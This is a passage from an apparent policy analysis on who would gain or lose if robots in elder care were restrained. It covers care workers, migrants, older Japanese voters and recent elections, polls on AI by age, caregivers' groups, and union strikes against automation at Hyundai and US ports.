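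If robots create care jobs and make them easier, restraint could harm some of the people it seems to protect. A woman who wants to work three mornings a week might not find a job, and a full-time care worker might quit sooner. A nurse who depends on night-shift pay, however, might benefit from restraint.

As with the quality of care, a law that exempted sensors and lifting aids would preserve most of these gains. A general-purpose robot that could wash and dress residents without help would replace care workers in a way that a bed sensor does not. But Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, so restraint would protect care workers' jobs only once robots could do more than fill that gap.

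### Why a shortage may not raise care workers' pay

Employers usually have to pay more when workers are scarce, but Japanese care work has been an exception for years. It has about twice as many openings per applicant as the average Japanese job, yet care workers earned an average of ¥965 an hour in 2017, only 7 percent above the average minimum wage of ¥902.

Fixed fees are one reason, since a home that raises wages can't charge more to cover them. The homes in the study are nonprofits, so they have no shareholder payments to cut. Suppose, for illustration, that wages take 60 percent of a home's income. A 10 percent raise would then take another 6 percent of income, and the home would have to cut staff or other spending. Japan's 2.03 percent fee increase for fiscal 2026 would pay for a raise of about 3.4 percent if all of it went to wages.

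This is why care workers in the 100-hour example gain from restraint only if the price of care can rise. Those who work in private homes or for private clients could do better, because they or their employers can charge more.

Robots don't guarantee higher pay under a fixed fee either. They could free money for raises, and 59 percent of homes with robots were trying to improve wages, compared with 45 percent of homes without them. But the share of revenue spent on wages fell, which suggests that the savings did not go to the staff.

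### Care workers with injured backs

Lifting people is one of the hardest parts of care work. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3 percent of people who had left care jobs named lower back pain as a reason. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked the managers of more than 700 nursing homes about lifting robots, and more than 85 percent agreed that the robots reduced workers' physical burden. Managers may see more benefit than the workers who have to wear the robots.

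Findings from other industries are mostly similar. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) describes studies in the United States, Germany and Italy that link robots to fewer workplace injuries. In Norwegian manufacturing, however, robots increased sick leave, including for muscle and joint problems among routine manual workers. Some people who lose a job to robots also end up on disability benefits.

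Today's lifting aids still need someone to operate them. A general-purpose robot that lifted a resident while the worker stood by and talked would spare the worker's back altogether. A 50-year-old whose back will last another three years would lose more from a five-year delay than a 25-year-old colleague would.

### Migrant care workers and the countries they leave

A country that slowed robots might try to hire more care workers from abroad. Japan has agreements covering care workers and nurses from Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, and added a broader work visa in 2019. South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elder care jobs by 2028, according to a Korean forecast cited by Eggleston and colleagues.

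Migrants who got care jobs because of restraint would probably gain a lot, since pay in Japan or South Korea is far higher than in the countries most of them come from. But many migrants choose to leave these jobs. A substantial share of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national exam between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, for reasons including language requirements, workplace culture and hard working conditions. Robots that made the work lighter might help some migrants stay.

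It isn't clear that slowing robots would bring in more migrants. In 2017, 21 percent of Japanese nursing homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14 percent of those without. Homes short of staff may try both robots and foreign workers. The subsidy method shows no clear effect of robots on hiring from abroad, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The data also predate the 2019 visa.

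Restraint would have mixed effects on the countries that migrants leave. Families receive money from abroad, and the prospect of a job in Japan may persuade more young people to train as nurses. But a woman who leaves Hanoi to do care work in Osaka can't look after her own mother. Sending countries are aging too, and robots that became cheap in Japan might later have helped them. Restraint could therefore move part of the care shortage to poorer countries, whose citizens would have no vote on the policy.

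### Workers at robot makers

People who design and build general-purpose robots would lose most directly. Few such jobs exist so far, because factories make well under 20,000 humanoids a year, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the loss would be jobs that were never created, including those at motor and gearing suppliers and robot repair firms.

How much they would lose depends on the form of restraint. Plan A's limit on growth would still allow a lot of hiring, but its permit price could shrink the market considerably. Some engineers could move to specialized machines, as Vermeer and colleagues' proposals would encourage. A company that makes joints for humanoids might sell them to makers of patient lifts instead, but a start-up whose only product is a humanoid would find it harder to switch.

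## How much power do older voters have, and what do they use it for?

In Japan's general election of October 2024, people aged 60 and over made up 42 percent of eligible voters and cast about 48 percent of the votes. That makes it risky for a government to take money away from them. But older people don't vote as a bloc, and younger voters helped defeat the ruling party in 2025. Very little is known about whether an old electorate speeds up or slows down new technology.

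"Silver democracy" is the claim that a large, reliably voting older electorate shifts policy towards its own interests. "Silver" is a common Japanese word for things related to old age, and the political scientist Mitsuru Uchida used the phrase as a book title in 1986. Former German president Roman Herzog coined a similar word, *Rentnerdemokratie*, or pensioners' democracy.

Yakushiji (2016), in *“Silver Democracy” Likely Winner in July Election*, gives a typical example. In June 2016, a month before a national election, the Japanese government began paying ¥30,000 each to 11 million older people on low incomes, at a cost of more than ¥300 billion. Meanwhile it delayed a plan for student grants, and more than 23,000 small children were waiting for a daycare place. The timing suggests the government was seeking votes, though the recipients were poor as well as old. The government also postponed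 a rise in the consumption tax. Yakushiji criticizes this as pandering to older voters, but about 60 percent of all voters seem to have supported the delay.

### From voters to votes

A group's share of the votes depends on its size and on how many of its members turn out:

share of votes = share of eligible voters × group's turnout / overall turnout

After the 2024 election, Japan's interior ministry counted voters by age in 188 polling districts across the country. In the results, which Kanagawa Prefecture has posted, turnout was 63.0 percent among people aged 60 and over and 55.0 percent overall. The older group's share of the votes was therefore

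42.0 × 63.0 / 55.0 ≈ 48 percent

| Age | Share of eligible voters, 2024 | Turnout, October 2024 | Share of votes, October 2024 | Turnout, July 2025 | Share of votes, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 25% | 40% | 19% | 52% | 22% |
| 40 to 59 | 33% | 56% | 33% | 61% | 34% |
| 60 and over | 42% | 63% | 48% | 62% | 44% |

The 2025 columns are estimates that apply turnout by age in the 2025 upper house election to the 2024 electorate. The turnout figures come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

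Older people's voting power comes mostly from their numbers. If every age group had voted at the same rate in 2024, people aged 60 and over would still have cast 42 percent of the votes. Their higher turnout added only about six percentage points to that share, and two thirds of this gain disappeared nine months later, when many more young people voted.

If a party gains 10 percentage points among voters aged 60 and over, its national vote share rises by 4.8 points at 2024 turnout. The same gain among voters under 40 adds 1.9 points at 2024 turnout, or 2.2 points at 2025 turnout.

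The turnout gap between younger and older people in Japan used to be much smaller. In 1967, 67 percent of people in their twenties voted, compared with 77 percent of those in their sixties, according to the interior ministry. People over 70 voted less often that year than people in their twenties. By 2024, turnout had fallen to 35 percent among people in their twenties but only to 68 percent among those in their sixties. An OECD study found a turnout gap of 25 percentage points between Japanese people aged 55 and over and those under 35, about twice the OECD average.

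The United States has a younger electorate than Japan, but its turnout gap between young and old is even larger in midterm elections, when the presidency isn't on the ballot. In 2022, 64 percent of eligible Americans over 60 voted, about two and a half times the 26 percent turnout among those under 30, according to the political scientist David Hopkins, quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026).

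Turnout among Americans under 30 was much the same in the 2026 midterms, at 27 percent, according to Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026). Overall turnout was 49 percent on a provisional count, the second highest for a midterm since 1914, according to *美 중간선거 투표율 49%⋯1914년 이후 두 번째로 높아* (최, 2026). If people under 30 make up about a fifth of eligible voters, they cast roughly 11 percent of the votes (20 × 27 / 49). If people over 60 make up about 30 percent of eligible voters and voted at their 2022 rate, they cast about 39 percent.

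### How an old electorate could change policy

Aging can affect a democracy through who votes, who gets elected and what the government then does.

Japan's electoral map also gives older voters more weight. Rural populations are older, and rural districts have had fewer voters per seat than urban ones, so a rural vote has sometimes counted two, three or even six times as much as an urban vote. The Supreme Court found that five of the eight national elections between 2009 and 2019 fell short of the constitution's requirement of equal votes. People aged 50 and over cast about two thirds of the votes in 2024, and as the population ages, they would cast nearly four fifths by 2060 at current turnout rates.

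Old electorates may also elect old politicians, though the typical Japanese lawmaker is no older than the electorate. The winners of Japan's February 2026 general election were 54.7 years old on average, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House Election Winners Aged 54.7 on Average* (2026). In the ministry's 2024 sample, the median eligible voter was 54 and the median person who actually voted was 59. However, only six of the 465 winners were in their twenties. Candidates for the lower house must be at least 25 and put down a deposit of ¥3 million, which few people that age can spare.

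Some evidence suggests that politicians' age affects how they spend public money. The political scientist Charles McClean studied local politics in Japan and found that younger mayors invested more in child welfare, while older mayors put more into short-term benefits for older people. Towns that choose a young mayor may already have wanted more spending on children, so the mayor's age may not be the whole cause.

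Older voters' effect on policy is the hardest to establish. Japan spends more than 9 percent of its GDP on old-age and survivors' benefits and only 1.6 percent on families and children, a ratio of about six to one. The average for rich countries is 3.6 to one. Older voters could explain Japan's high ratio, but a high ratio can have other causes. It is 11 to one in the United States, which has a much younger population, because American governments spend very little on families, and that has little to do with how many old people vote. A country with more pensioners will also spend more on pensions even if nobody votes selfishly.

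### Do older voters care less about growth?

In *Aging advanced capitalist democracies* (2026), the political scientist Tim Vlandas makes the most developed argument that older voters hold back an economy. He argues that older voters care more about pensions than other voters do, care less about child care, families and education, and are less likely to punish a government for slow growth or unemployment. In his account, governments therefore protect pensions at the expense of spending that would help the economy grow, and respond more weakly to recessions, so the economy grows more slowly.

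Vlandas tests these steps on data from 21 rich democracies since the 1960s. One method, fixed-effects regression, compares each country mainly with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Italy and Sweden. Another uses an instrumental variable, which changes how old a country is but should not otherwise affect its growth. A third, mediation analysis, estimates how much of the link between aging and growth passes through government policy. This matters because an aging country has fewer workers, so it would probably grow more slowly even if older people never voted.

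An earlier essay by Vlandas, *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023), describes his study with Abel Bojar of 65 elections in more than 25 countries. Pensioners did not punish governments for high unemployment, but they were less likely to vote for a government after high inflation. This fits their finances, since they have no jobs to lose but inflation can reduce what their pensions buy. More surprisingly, a weak stock market made no clear difference to their votes, although many of them live partly on savings.

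Surveys also find age differences in what people want the government to pay for. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, older people were more likely to oppose moving money from pensions to unemployment insurance and help for young job seekers. Across 12 rich countries, older people were generally less supportive of education spending, and in most of those countries the divide between age groups was wider than that between income groups.

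The link to actual government spending is weaker. Countries with more old people spend more on pensions in total, but not necessarily more on each pensioner. An older country could therefore have less money for schools simply because more people have reached pension age, even if older voters have won no concessions.

If Vlandas is right, a government that slowed robots could lose fewer votes than the economic cost would suggest. The largest cost to contributors would probably be slower growth, and older voters, who cast nearly half the votes in Japan, would be the least likely to punish the government for it. More expensive care would be a greater political risk, because older voters would face higher prices.

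Kate Alexander-Shaw, a political scientist and an editor at the journal that published Vlandas' essay, doubts that older people's views follow so directly from their finances. Alexander-Shaw points out in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age* that 60 percent of British people over 65 name the economy as an important problem facing the country. Four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. People also consider what is fair and what would help their families, and politicians and newspapers influence their views on both. Low inflation and independent central banks don't prove that pensioners are powerful, because many businesses also wanted these policies.

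Vlandas accepts some of this. The argument requires only that most people are partly self-interested, and it allows for concern about grandchildren. The disagreement is about which motive decides votes. The 65 elections are better evidence on this than the British surveys, because someone can call the economy important and still vote for a government that has run it badly. The surveys are more useful for showing how divided older people are. If four in ten want more money for schools, a politician can't assume that cutting school funding to protect pensions will please all older voters.

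### What older Japanese people say they want

Yasuo Takao, a researcher at Curtin University in Australia, reported in Asia Times in 2023 that no study had yet found clear evidence that older voters in Japan voted selfishly. Japan has so many older voters that such evidence should be easiest to find there. In Japanese government surveys, older people supported limits on social security as much as other age groups did.

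In 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, Japan's Cabinet Office asked people aged 60 and over in several countries whether government policy should put the young or the old first. In Japan, 31 percent said the young, compared with 17 percent in Germany and Sweden and 14 percent in the United States.

Takao suggests several reasons. The debate that followed public worry about the cost of social security in the early 2000s may have persuaded older people that it had to be limited. Nearly half of Japanese men aged 60 to 70 still work, and they may feel they have more in common with younger colleagues than with other pensioners. Long-term care insurance may also have made older people less politically active, because it covers everyone who needs care, regardless of income or family, and so gives them less reason to campaign for help.

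The survey is weak evidence of how people would vote. Respondents give up nothing by saying the young should come first, and even in Japan fewer than a third said so. The survey still suggests that a Japanese politician could ask older people to make a sacrifice for their grandchildren with some hope of success. Accepting restraint would be such a sacrifice if they believed AI was dangerous.

### What happened in the 2025 and 2026 elections

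In 2022, the mayor of Fukuoka, a large Japanese city, said older people already so outnumbered the young that it would make no difference if every young person voted. The upper house election of July 2025 was a good test of this claim. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost heavily, and the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito gained the most. Both did much better than the LDP among voters aged 18 to 40, according to The Diplomat's *The Japanese Youth Strike Back*.

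The Democratic Party for the People campaigned on raising take-home pay. Its best-known promise was to raise the income at which people start paying income tax from ¥1.03 million to ¥1.78 million a year. A worker taxed at 10 percent would save about ¥75,000 a year, some 45 times what the 5 percent rise in care costs described earlier would add to an ordinary employee's premiums. Sanseito, a nationalist party that campaigned heavily against immigration, promised to cap taxes and social insurance payments at a combined 35 percent of national income. Cutting contributions by that much would put pressure on the programs older people rely on.

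People under 40 cast only about 22 percent of the votes, so both parties also needed support from older people. But young people's votes, together with higher turnout, were enough to hurt a ruling party that was already losing support over stagnant wages and rising prices.

Seven months later, the LDP won the largest victory in its history under a new leader, Sanae Takaichi. It took 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, up from 198 (Soeya, 2026, *The public anxiety behind Sanae Takaichi’s landslide win*). Its share of the proportional vote, in which people choose a party instead of a local candidate, rose from 21.6 percent in 2025 to 36.7 percent. Most of its seats came from single-member districts, where it won 249 of 289.

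Young people welcomed the ruling LDP's victory more than the public as a whole did, so older voters did not impose it over their objections, as the idea of silver democracy might suggest. The Star's *Poll* (2026), taken just after the election, found that 63 percent of people aged 18 to 39 welcomed the result, compared with 55 percent of all respondents. Adnkronos' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026) reports an exit poll in which the LDP led in every age group among voters with no party allegiance. Age divided voters far more sharply in Britain's 2019 election, when nearly 70 percent of people over 70 voted Conservative and 56 percent of those aged 18 to 24 voted Labour.

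Turnout may have shifted back toward older people in 2026. In the city of Shizuoka, it fell from 45 to 38 percent among people in their twenties between the 2025 and 2026 elections and rose from 66 to 69 percent among people in their seventies, according to the city's figures. In Machida, a city in western Tokyo, people aged 60 and over made up 40 percent of eligible voters and cast 44 percent of the votes, judging by Machida City's *2026年2月8日執行 衆議院議員選挙 年代別投票者数・投票率表*. Two cities aren't enough to show a national trend, but their figures suggest that the 2025 surge in young people's turnout may not last.

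The parties mostly avoided making the old and the young compete for money. Nearly all of them promised to cut or abolish the consumption tax (Yamamura and Todo 2026, *Voter Switching and Policy Preferences*). The LDP offered to remove the tax on food for two years, which would help both pensioners and packers. Team Mirai, a new party founded by an AI engineer, was the only major party to oppose the tax cuts, because it was worried about public debt.

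Yamamura and Todo surveyed voters just after the election and argue that immigration did more than economics to bring people back to the LDP, since almost every party was offering tax relief. About a third of people who voted for Sanseito in 2025 switched to the LDP. The survey left out people over 70, who cast about 30 percent of the votes in 2024, so it can't show what the oldest voters thought. Nakano and Szechenyi report in *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election* that voters in other surveys cared most about the economy, especially inflation, followed by social security and pensions.

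The two elections are evidence against a strong version of silver democracy. Older voters could not save the LDP in 2025, and in 2026 the young and the old mostly moved in the same direction. A weaker version still holds, because no party that hoped to govern could risk campaigning on pension cuts.

### How people might vote on a new technology

All of this concerns taxes, benefits and leaders, not technology. Older voters' interests in a decision to slow robots depend on whether they would work alongside the robots or receive help from them.

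*Vested Interests and Resistance to Technology Adoption*, by the economists Canton, de Groot and Nahuis, uses an overlapping-generations model to explain why voters might block a technology that would make the economy richer. In such a model, people of different ages live at the same time and have different numbers of years ahead of them. A new technology makes goods cheaper, which raises everyone's real income, but workers have to make an effort to learn it. Each age group weighs the higher income against the effort of learning, and the majority decides. If most voters would lose from the change, they keep the old technology and the economy grows more slowly.

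Older workers are the likeliest losers, because they pay the full cost of learning but have few working years left in which to benefit. Suppose that a technology raises a worker's real income by b a year, that learning it costs c once, and that everyone retires at 65. Ignoring interest, a worker aged a gains

b × (65 − a) − c

Workers gain from the technology if its benefits over the years until they turn 65 exceed the effort of learning it. If the technology is worth ¥100,000 a year to each worker and learning it takes ¥1 million worth of effort, workers under 55 vote for it and those aged 55 to 64 vote against it. If learning it takes ¥2 million worth of effort, the dividing line drops to 45.

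Applying these invented costs to the votes Japanese people cast in 2024 shows how much depends on retired voters. For simplicity, everyone under 65 counts as a worker and everyone else as retired.

| Cost of learning | Workers in favor | Workers against | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥1 million | 43% of votes | 17% | 40% |
| ¥2 million | 25% of votes | 35% | 40% |

In both rows, retired people decide the result if they all vote the same way. At the higher cost, most workers oppose the technology, but it passes by 65 to 35 if retired people support it. At the lower cost, most workers favor it, but retired people could still block it by 57 to 43.

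Retired people who would use robots and older workers who would have to adapt to them have opposite interests in how soon robots arrive. A 62-year-old care worker may have to learn to supervise a robot just before she retires, which gives her a reason to want robots later. The 88-year-old woman she lifts would have to get used to the machine, but she would benefit from the first day and doesn't have many years to wait.

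Most retired people fall between the two. They are healthy enough to manage without a robot but may need one in ten years. In the meantime they would benefit from cheaper goods, unless robots also put their children out of work.

The model assumes that workers who learn a new technology end up better off, so it fits general-purpose robots less well if they replace workers altogether. A warehouse packer who loses a job to a robot may instead earn less every year until retirement. If the loss is ¥300,000 a year, a 30-year-old would lose ¥10.5 million by the age of 65 and a 60-year-old ¥1.5 million. Young workers in exposed jobs could then have the strongest reason to vote to slow robots, the reverse of what the model predicts.

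Canton, de Groot and Nahuis also find that, if people readily trade leisure for more goods, tougher competition between firms can weaken resistance to new technology, because workers then receive more of the gains. The same reasoning suggests that older workers would object less to robots if their employer paid for the training and shared the savings.

### Stronger over budgets than over machines

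Older voters have a good deal of power to stop sudden and visible losses. In Britain's 2017 election, Theresa May's government lost its majority partly because of a plan that would have made people pay for care out of the value of their homes. Alexander-Shaw, who is otherwise skeptical about silver democracy, accepts this as a case of older people voting in their own interests on a single issue. Japan's delay in deciding whether to raise user charges for care may be a milder case.

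Older voters have less power over gradual changes. Japan has slowly shifted more of the cost of care insurance onto people aged 65 and over, and they have kept voting for the parties that did it. A delay in getting robots would be even harder to notice than a slowly rising premium.

We can mostly only guess how much power older voters have over technology. The elections that Bojar and Vlandas studied can show how pensioners respond to inflation and unemployment, but not how they would respond to a ban on a machine. The Cabinet Office asked which generation should come first, but the answers don't show whether older people think delaying robots would help or harm their grandchildren. Canton, de Groot and Nahuis explain how voters could in theory block a technology, but general elections rarely let people vote on one. Even voters with strong views on robots have to choose a party for its whole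 program. The frailest people, who have the most to lose from a delay, are also among the least likely to vote.

If limits on robots did start to affect care, older voters would probably find it easier to demand more funding than more robots. Parties already know how to promise higher care budgets, and retired people can ask for them without having an opinion about AI. A government could then keep its limits on robots and face a larger bill for human care, and contributors, who cast fewer votes, would pay much of it.

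## Would the groups that lose fight for robots?

The groups that lose would probably not fight very hard for robots. Frail older people have the most to lose from restraint, but they vote less than other older people, and few of them can campaign. Family caregivers are short of time, and contributors would barely notice the cost. Unions have gone on strike to protect jobs from robots. The strongest opposition to restraint would probably come from companies that make or buy robots, and from governments that want a robot industry.

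### What older people think of AI

Most polls that compare age groups are American and ask about AI in general. In May 2026, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 79 percent of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found a much smaller age gap in general concern. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) draws on a Pew survey from February. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports on a May Fox News poll that asked registered voters about regulation.

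| View | Under 30 | 65 and over | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 55% | 59% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years | 73% | 63% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will be bad for society | 48% | 35% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% | Balara |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation | 66% | 88% | Balara |

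Older people are more supportive of regulation, while younger people are more pessimistic about what AI will do, especially to jobs. In the YouGov poll, 60 percent of people under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on. Retired people have no job to lose, and many have little experience of AI. Only 23 percent of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, compared with 66 percent of those under 30, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 21 percent of the older group were unsure how AI would affect society.

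That uncertainty may explain another difference between the polls. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no age gap on whether AI was advancing too quickly, with 61 to 65 percent of every age group agreeing. YouGov's published answers add up to 100 percent with no "unsure" responses. If unsure older people had to choose, many may have chosen "too fast".

An earlier Fox News poll, from December, seems to contradict the one from May. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that voters aged 65 and over were more willing than voters under 30 to press ahead with AI, although most people of every age preferred caution. In December, voters chose between careful development and rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". In May, the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation, with no mention of a rival country. Someone can want strict rules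 for AI companies and still not want to fall behind China. Older voters in December were also more inclined to put Congress in charge of AI, while younger voters preferred to let the industry monitor itself.

Opinion may also have changed between the two polls. Each poll covered only about 1,000 voters, and if a quarter of them were 65 or over, the figures for that group could be off by about six percentage points. The 15-point gap on urgency is probably too large to be due to chance.

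Older American voters might therefore support limits on robots if China accepted the same limits, and oppose them if it did not. In May they favored coordinating AI rules with other countries by 54 to 45 percent, a small majority for a treaty.

### Care robots are a different question

People can distrust AI and still want a robot that helps them to the toilet. When Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed adults of all ages in 2013, roughly two thirds said they would want care robots used if they needed care at home. Europeans were much more hostile in a 2012 European Commission survey, in which about 60 percent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people. Attitudes to robots across the European Union became less favorable over the next five years.

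The Japanese and European questions differed, so culture may explain only part of the gap. A robot that helps a care worker lift someone sounds very different from one that replaces the worker. Both surveys are also much older than today's AI. The Korean survey from October 2026 is more recent but very small, and older people gave mixed answers.

In the United States, a 2017 Pew survey included robot caregivers for older adults as one of four scenarios, according to The Robot Report. Pew also came close to asking about restraining robots in that survey. Dice's *Americans Back Policies Saving Jobs from Automation* (2017) reports that people responded especially strongly to the idea of mostly limiting robots and computers to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for humans. Care work only partly fits that rule, because talking to a lonely man is not dangerous, but lifting him several times a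 day can injure a worker's back.

### Frail people are not the typical older voters

A politician who worries about the older vote is mostly thinking of people healthy enough to vote. In Japan's 2024 general election, turnout was 68 percent among people in their sixties and about 60 percent among those aged 70 and over. The drop probably comes mostly from the oldest people. Suppose people in their seventies voted as often as those in their sixties. People over 80 make up about 12 of every 100 eligible voters, and those in their seventies about 16, so turnout among the over-80s would have been

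(28 × 60 − 16 × 68) / 12 ≈ 49 percent

Turnout must be lower still among those who need help to leave the house. About 6 million people in Japan use long-term care insurance. If a quarter of them voted (a guess), they would cast 1.5 million of about 56 million votes, or less than 3 percent.

Dementia doesn't usually take away the legal right to vote. Japan used to disenfranchise people under full guardianship, which courts can order for someone with severe dementia, but it ended that rule in 2013. Germany dropped a similar rule in 2019. But a woman with dementia may not know that an election is taking place, and someone has to bring her the ballot. Japanese election staff can fill it in for her, but she has to make her choice clear.

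Where older people live also affects whether they can vote. Election authorities in Japan let designated hospitals and care homes, mostly larger ones, hold absentee voting on the premises. Residents of other care homes have to get to a polling station. Japan has long reserved postal voting for people with severe disabilities or the highest level of care need. Someone two care levels below that who can't manage the stairs of their apartment building may be unable to vote unless somebody carries them down.

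Relatives could campaign on behalf of frail people if they had the time. Care homes could too, but they might put higher fees first, because higher fees would help nearly every home at once, while more general-purpose robots would help only if the robots worked.

### Caregivers' groups ask for money and leave

Family caregivers have an interest in robots that would save them time, and there are enough of them to matter politically. If 60 percent of Japan's 6.3 million family caregivers voted, they would cast nearly 7 percent of the votes. But a son who works all day and looks after his mother in the evening will struggle to attend a meeting about robot permits.

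The group also keeps losing members, because the role ends when the relative dies or moves into a home. On the earlier assumption that people need care for 4.5 years on average, the share of caregivers whose role ends in one year is

1 − e^(−1/4.5) ≈ 20 percent

An association with 10,000 active caregivers would have to recruit about 2,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. Some members stay after a parent's death and become the association's most experienced campaigners. But they no longer need a robot at home, and may care more about problems they remember, such as lost pay.

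Existing organizations mostly ask for things governments already know how to provide. AARP, which has tens of millions of members, supports a tax credit for working caregivers. Carers UK campaigns for higher benefits and paid leave, since British caregivers are now entitled to only a week of unpaid leave each year. Alzheimer's Association Japan, which represents people with dementia and their families, has opposed higher charges for users of care insurance. In Germany, the draft law that would cut pension contributions for family caregivers is a more urgent issue for their organizations than robots.

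These demands are sensible because a tax credit pays out next year, while a campaign against restraint might produce a useful home robot in five years, or never. Caregivers' groups would probably join a fight over robots only once members had used robots that worked and then found they could not get another. A law that took Brenda Marquis' robot out of her apartment would immediately create an opponent, but families might not notice a law that kept them from ever getting one.

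### Contributors would have to notice the cost

Contributors have many votes, and in Japan's 2025 election they helped punish the government. Employers also want low premiums, and business federations lobby on the issue.

Before contributors would fight for robots, they would have to connect a higher premium with having fewer of them. An employee whose premium rose by ¥140 a month, as in the earlier example, would probably blame aging or the government, and would be mostly right. Slower growth would cost her more than the premium increase, but she can't see the raise she would have received with more robots.

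Survey experiments suggest that opponents of slowing robots could get people's attention by talking about prices. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a labor-saving technology, then rated the fairness of the decision from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.23 among people who read only about lost jobs and lower wages, and 3.68 among those who also read, in vague terms, that prices could fall and some jobs would appear.

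The remaining people saw tables that randomly combined different changes in prices, jobs and wages, which let the researchers measure how much each change mattered. Price mattered most, with an average rating of 3.52 when the price of the product halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. Larger job losses and deeper wage cuts made the decision seem less fair. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports a separate experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed price changes at least as heavily as changes in employment, both for AI and for moving jobs abroad.

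This is useful evidence that voters won't protect jobs at any price. But halving the price moved the average rating by only a third of a point, and nobody expects restraint to double the price of care. The products were cars, planes, smartphones and vaccines, not care. The researchers deliberately included fewer people over 65, so the results provide little evidence about the voters most likely to need care soon.

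Views on policy didn't change with ratings of fairness either. Whatever people read, their support for a tax on automation, guaranteed jobs and other measures stayed about the same, and retraining was always the most popular. Someone may think a company is right to buy robots and still want the government to help the workers.

Even people who want the government to act rarely do anything about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among those who had not read a political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, only about 3 percent went to the website and signed one. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose a petition that called for both promoting the technology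 and protecting workers, 36 percent one that focused on its dangers, and 12 percent one that favored it.

The experiment also tested political messages about AI. An optimistic or balanced message made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign any petition, while a pessimistic one raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points. Reassuring people about robots may make them less inclined to act, which is a problem for a party that wants them to campaign for robots. Opponents of robots seem to have the easier message. The effects are small, but 3 percent of a country is still a lot of people.

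Party politics could change this. Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred education and retraining. These views already followed party lines to some extent. If one party backed restraint, some contributors would probably oppose it just because they vote for the other party.

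### Unions have fought robots, with mixed results

Workers as a whole are not hostile to robots. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, found that more expected technologies such as robots and AI to improve than to harm their safety, pay and autonomy. Those who felt valued by their employer were more optimistic. Unions tend to act when an employer announces a particular machine for a particular workplace.

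The clearest dispute so far over general-purpose robots is at Hyundai Motor. The South Korean carmaker owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use humanoids at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later elsewhere. In January 2026 the union at its Korean factories warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without the union's agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

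In June, more than 86 percent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike. According to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026), the union demanded guaranteed jobs and working conditions as AI arrives. It also wanted a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit.

Partial strikes followed, then the first full-day strike in ten years. The strikes lasted 60 hours in total, and Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than ₩2.3 trillion in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That is about ₩58 million, or $42,000, in lost sales per union member. Very few groups of voters could impose losses that large.

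The union got much less on robots than it had asked for. The company agreed to discuss employment when it starts new businesses and to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, as AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports. It also promised to share information about new projects. The company says the union accepted in return that robotics is essential to Hyundai's survival. Workers received higher base pay and a bonus of more than four months' pay.

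*현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) reports that 61.55 percent of the members who voted approved the deal. The article lists pay, retirement and the return of dismissed workers among the main points of conflict, but not robots. The threat from Atlas may have helped to bring people out on strike, but the union settled mainly for money. It will have another chance to bargain over robots before they reach Korean factories, but its members have no power over the factory in Georgia.

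American dockworkers won more. In October 2024, 45,000 of them went on strike for three days, partly because they feared semi-automated cranes would replace them, according to Fortune (2025). According to Wiseman's *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* (2025), the resulting contract lets ports introduce more new technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, and it bars full automation. It also raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025), the dockworkers' union, says the contract runs until September 2030 and that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it.

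The dockworkers could strike at 14 ports from Boston to Houston, and a long strike would have hurt American factories and shops within weeks. Donald Trump, then about to return to the presidency, also backed them, writing that the savings from automation were nowhere near worth the harm to workers. The union says his support helped secure the deal. So a fairly small group can slow automation when a strike would hurt many other people and a politician sees something to gain from taking its side.

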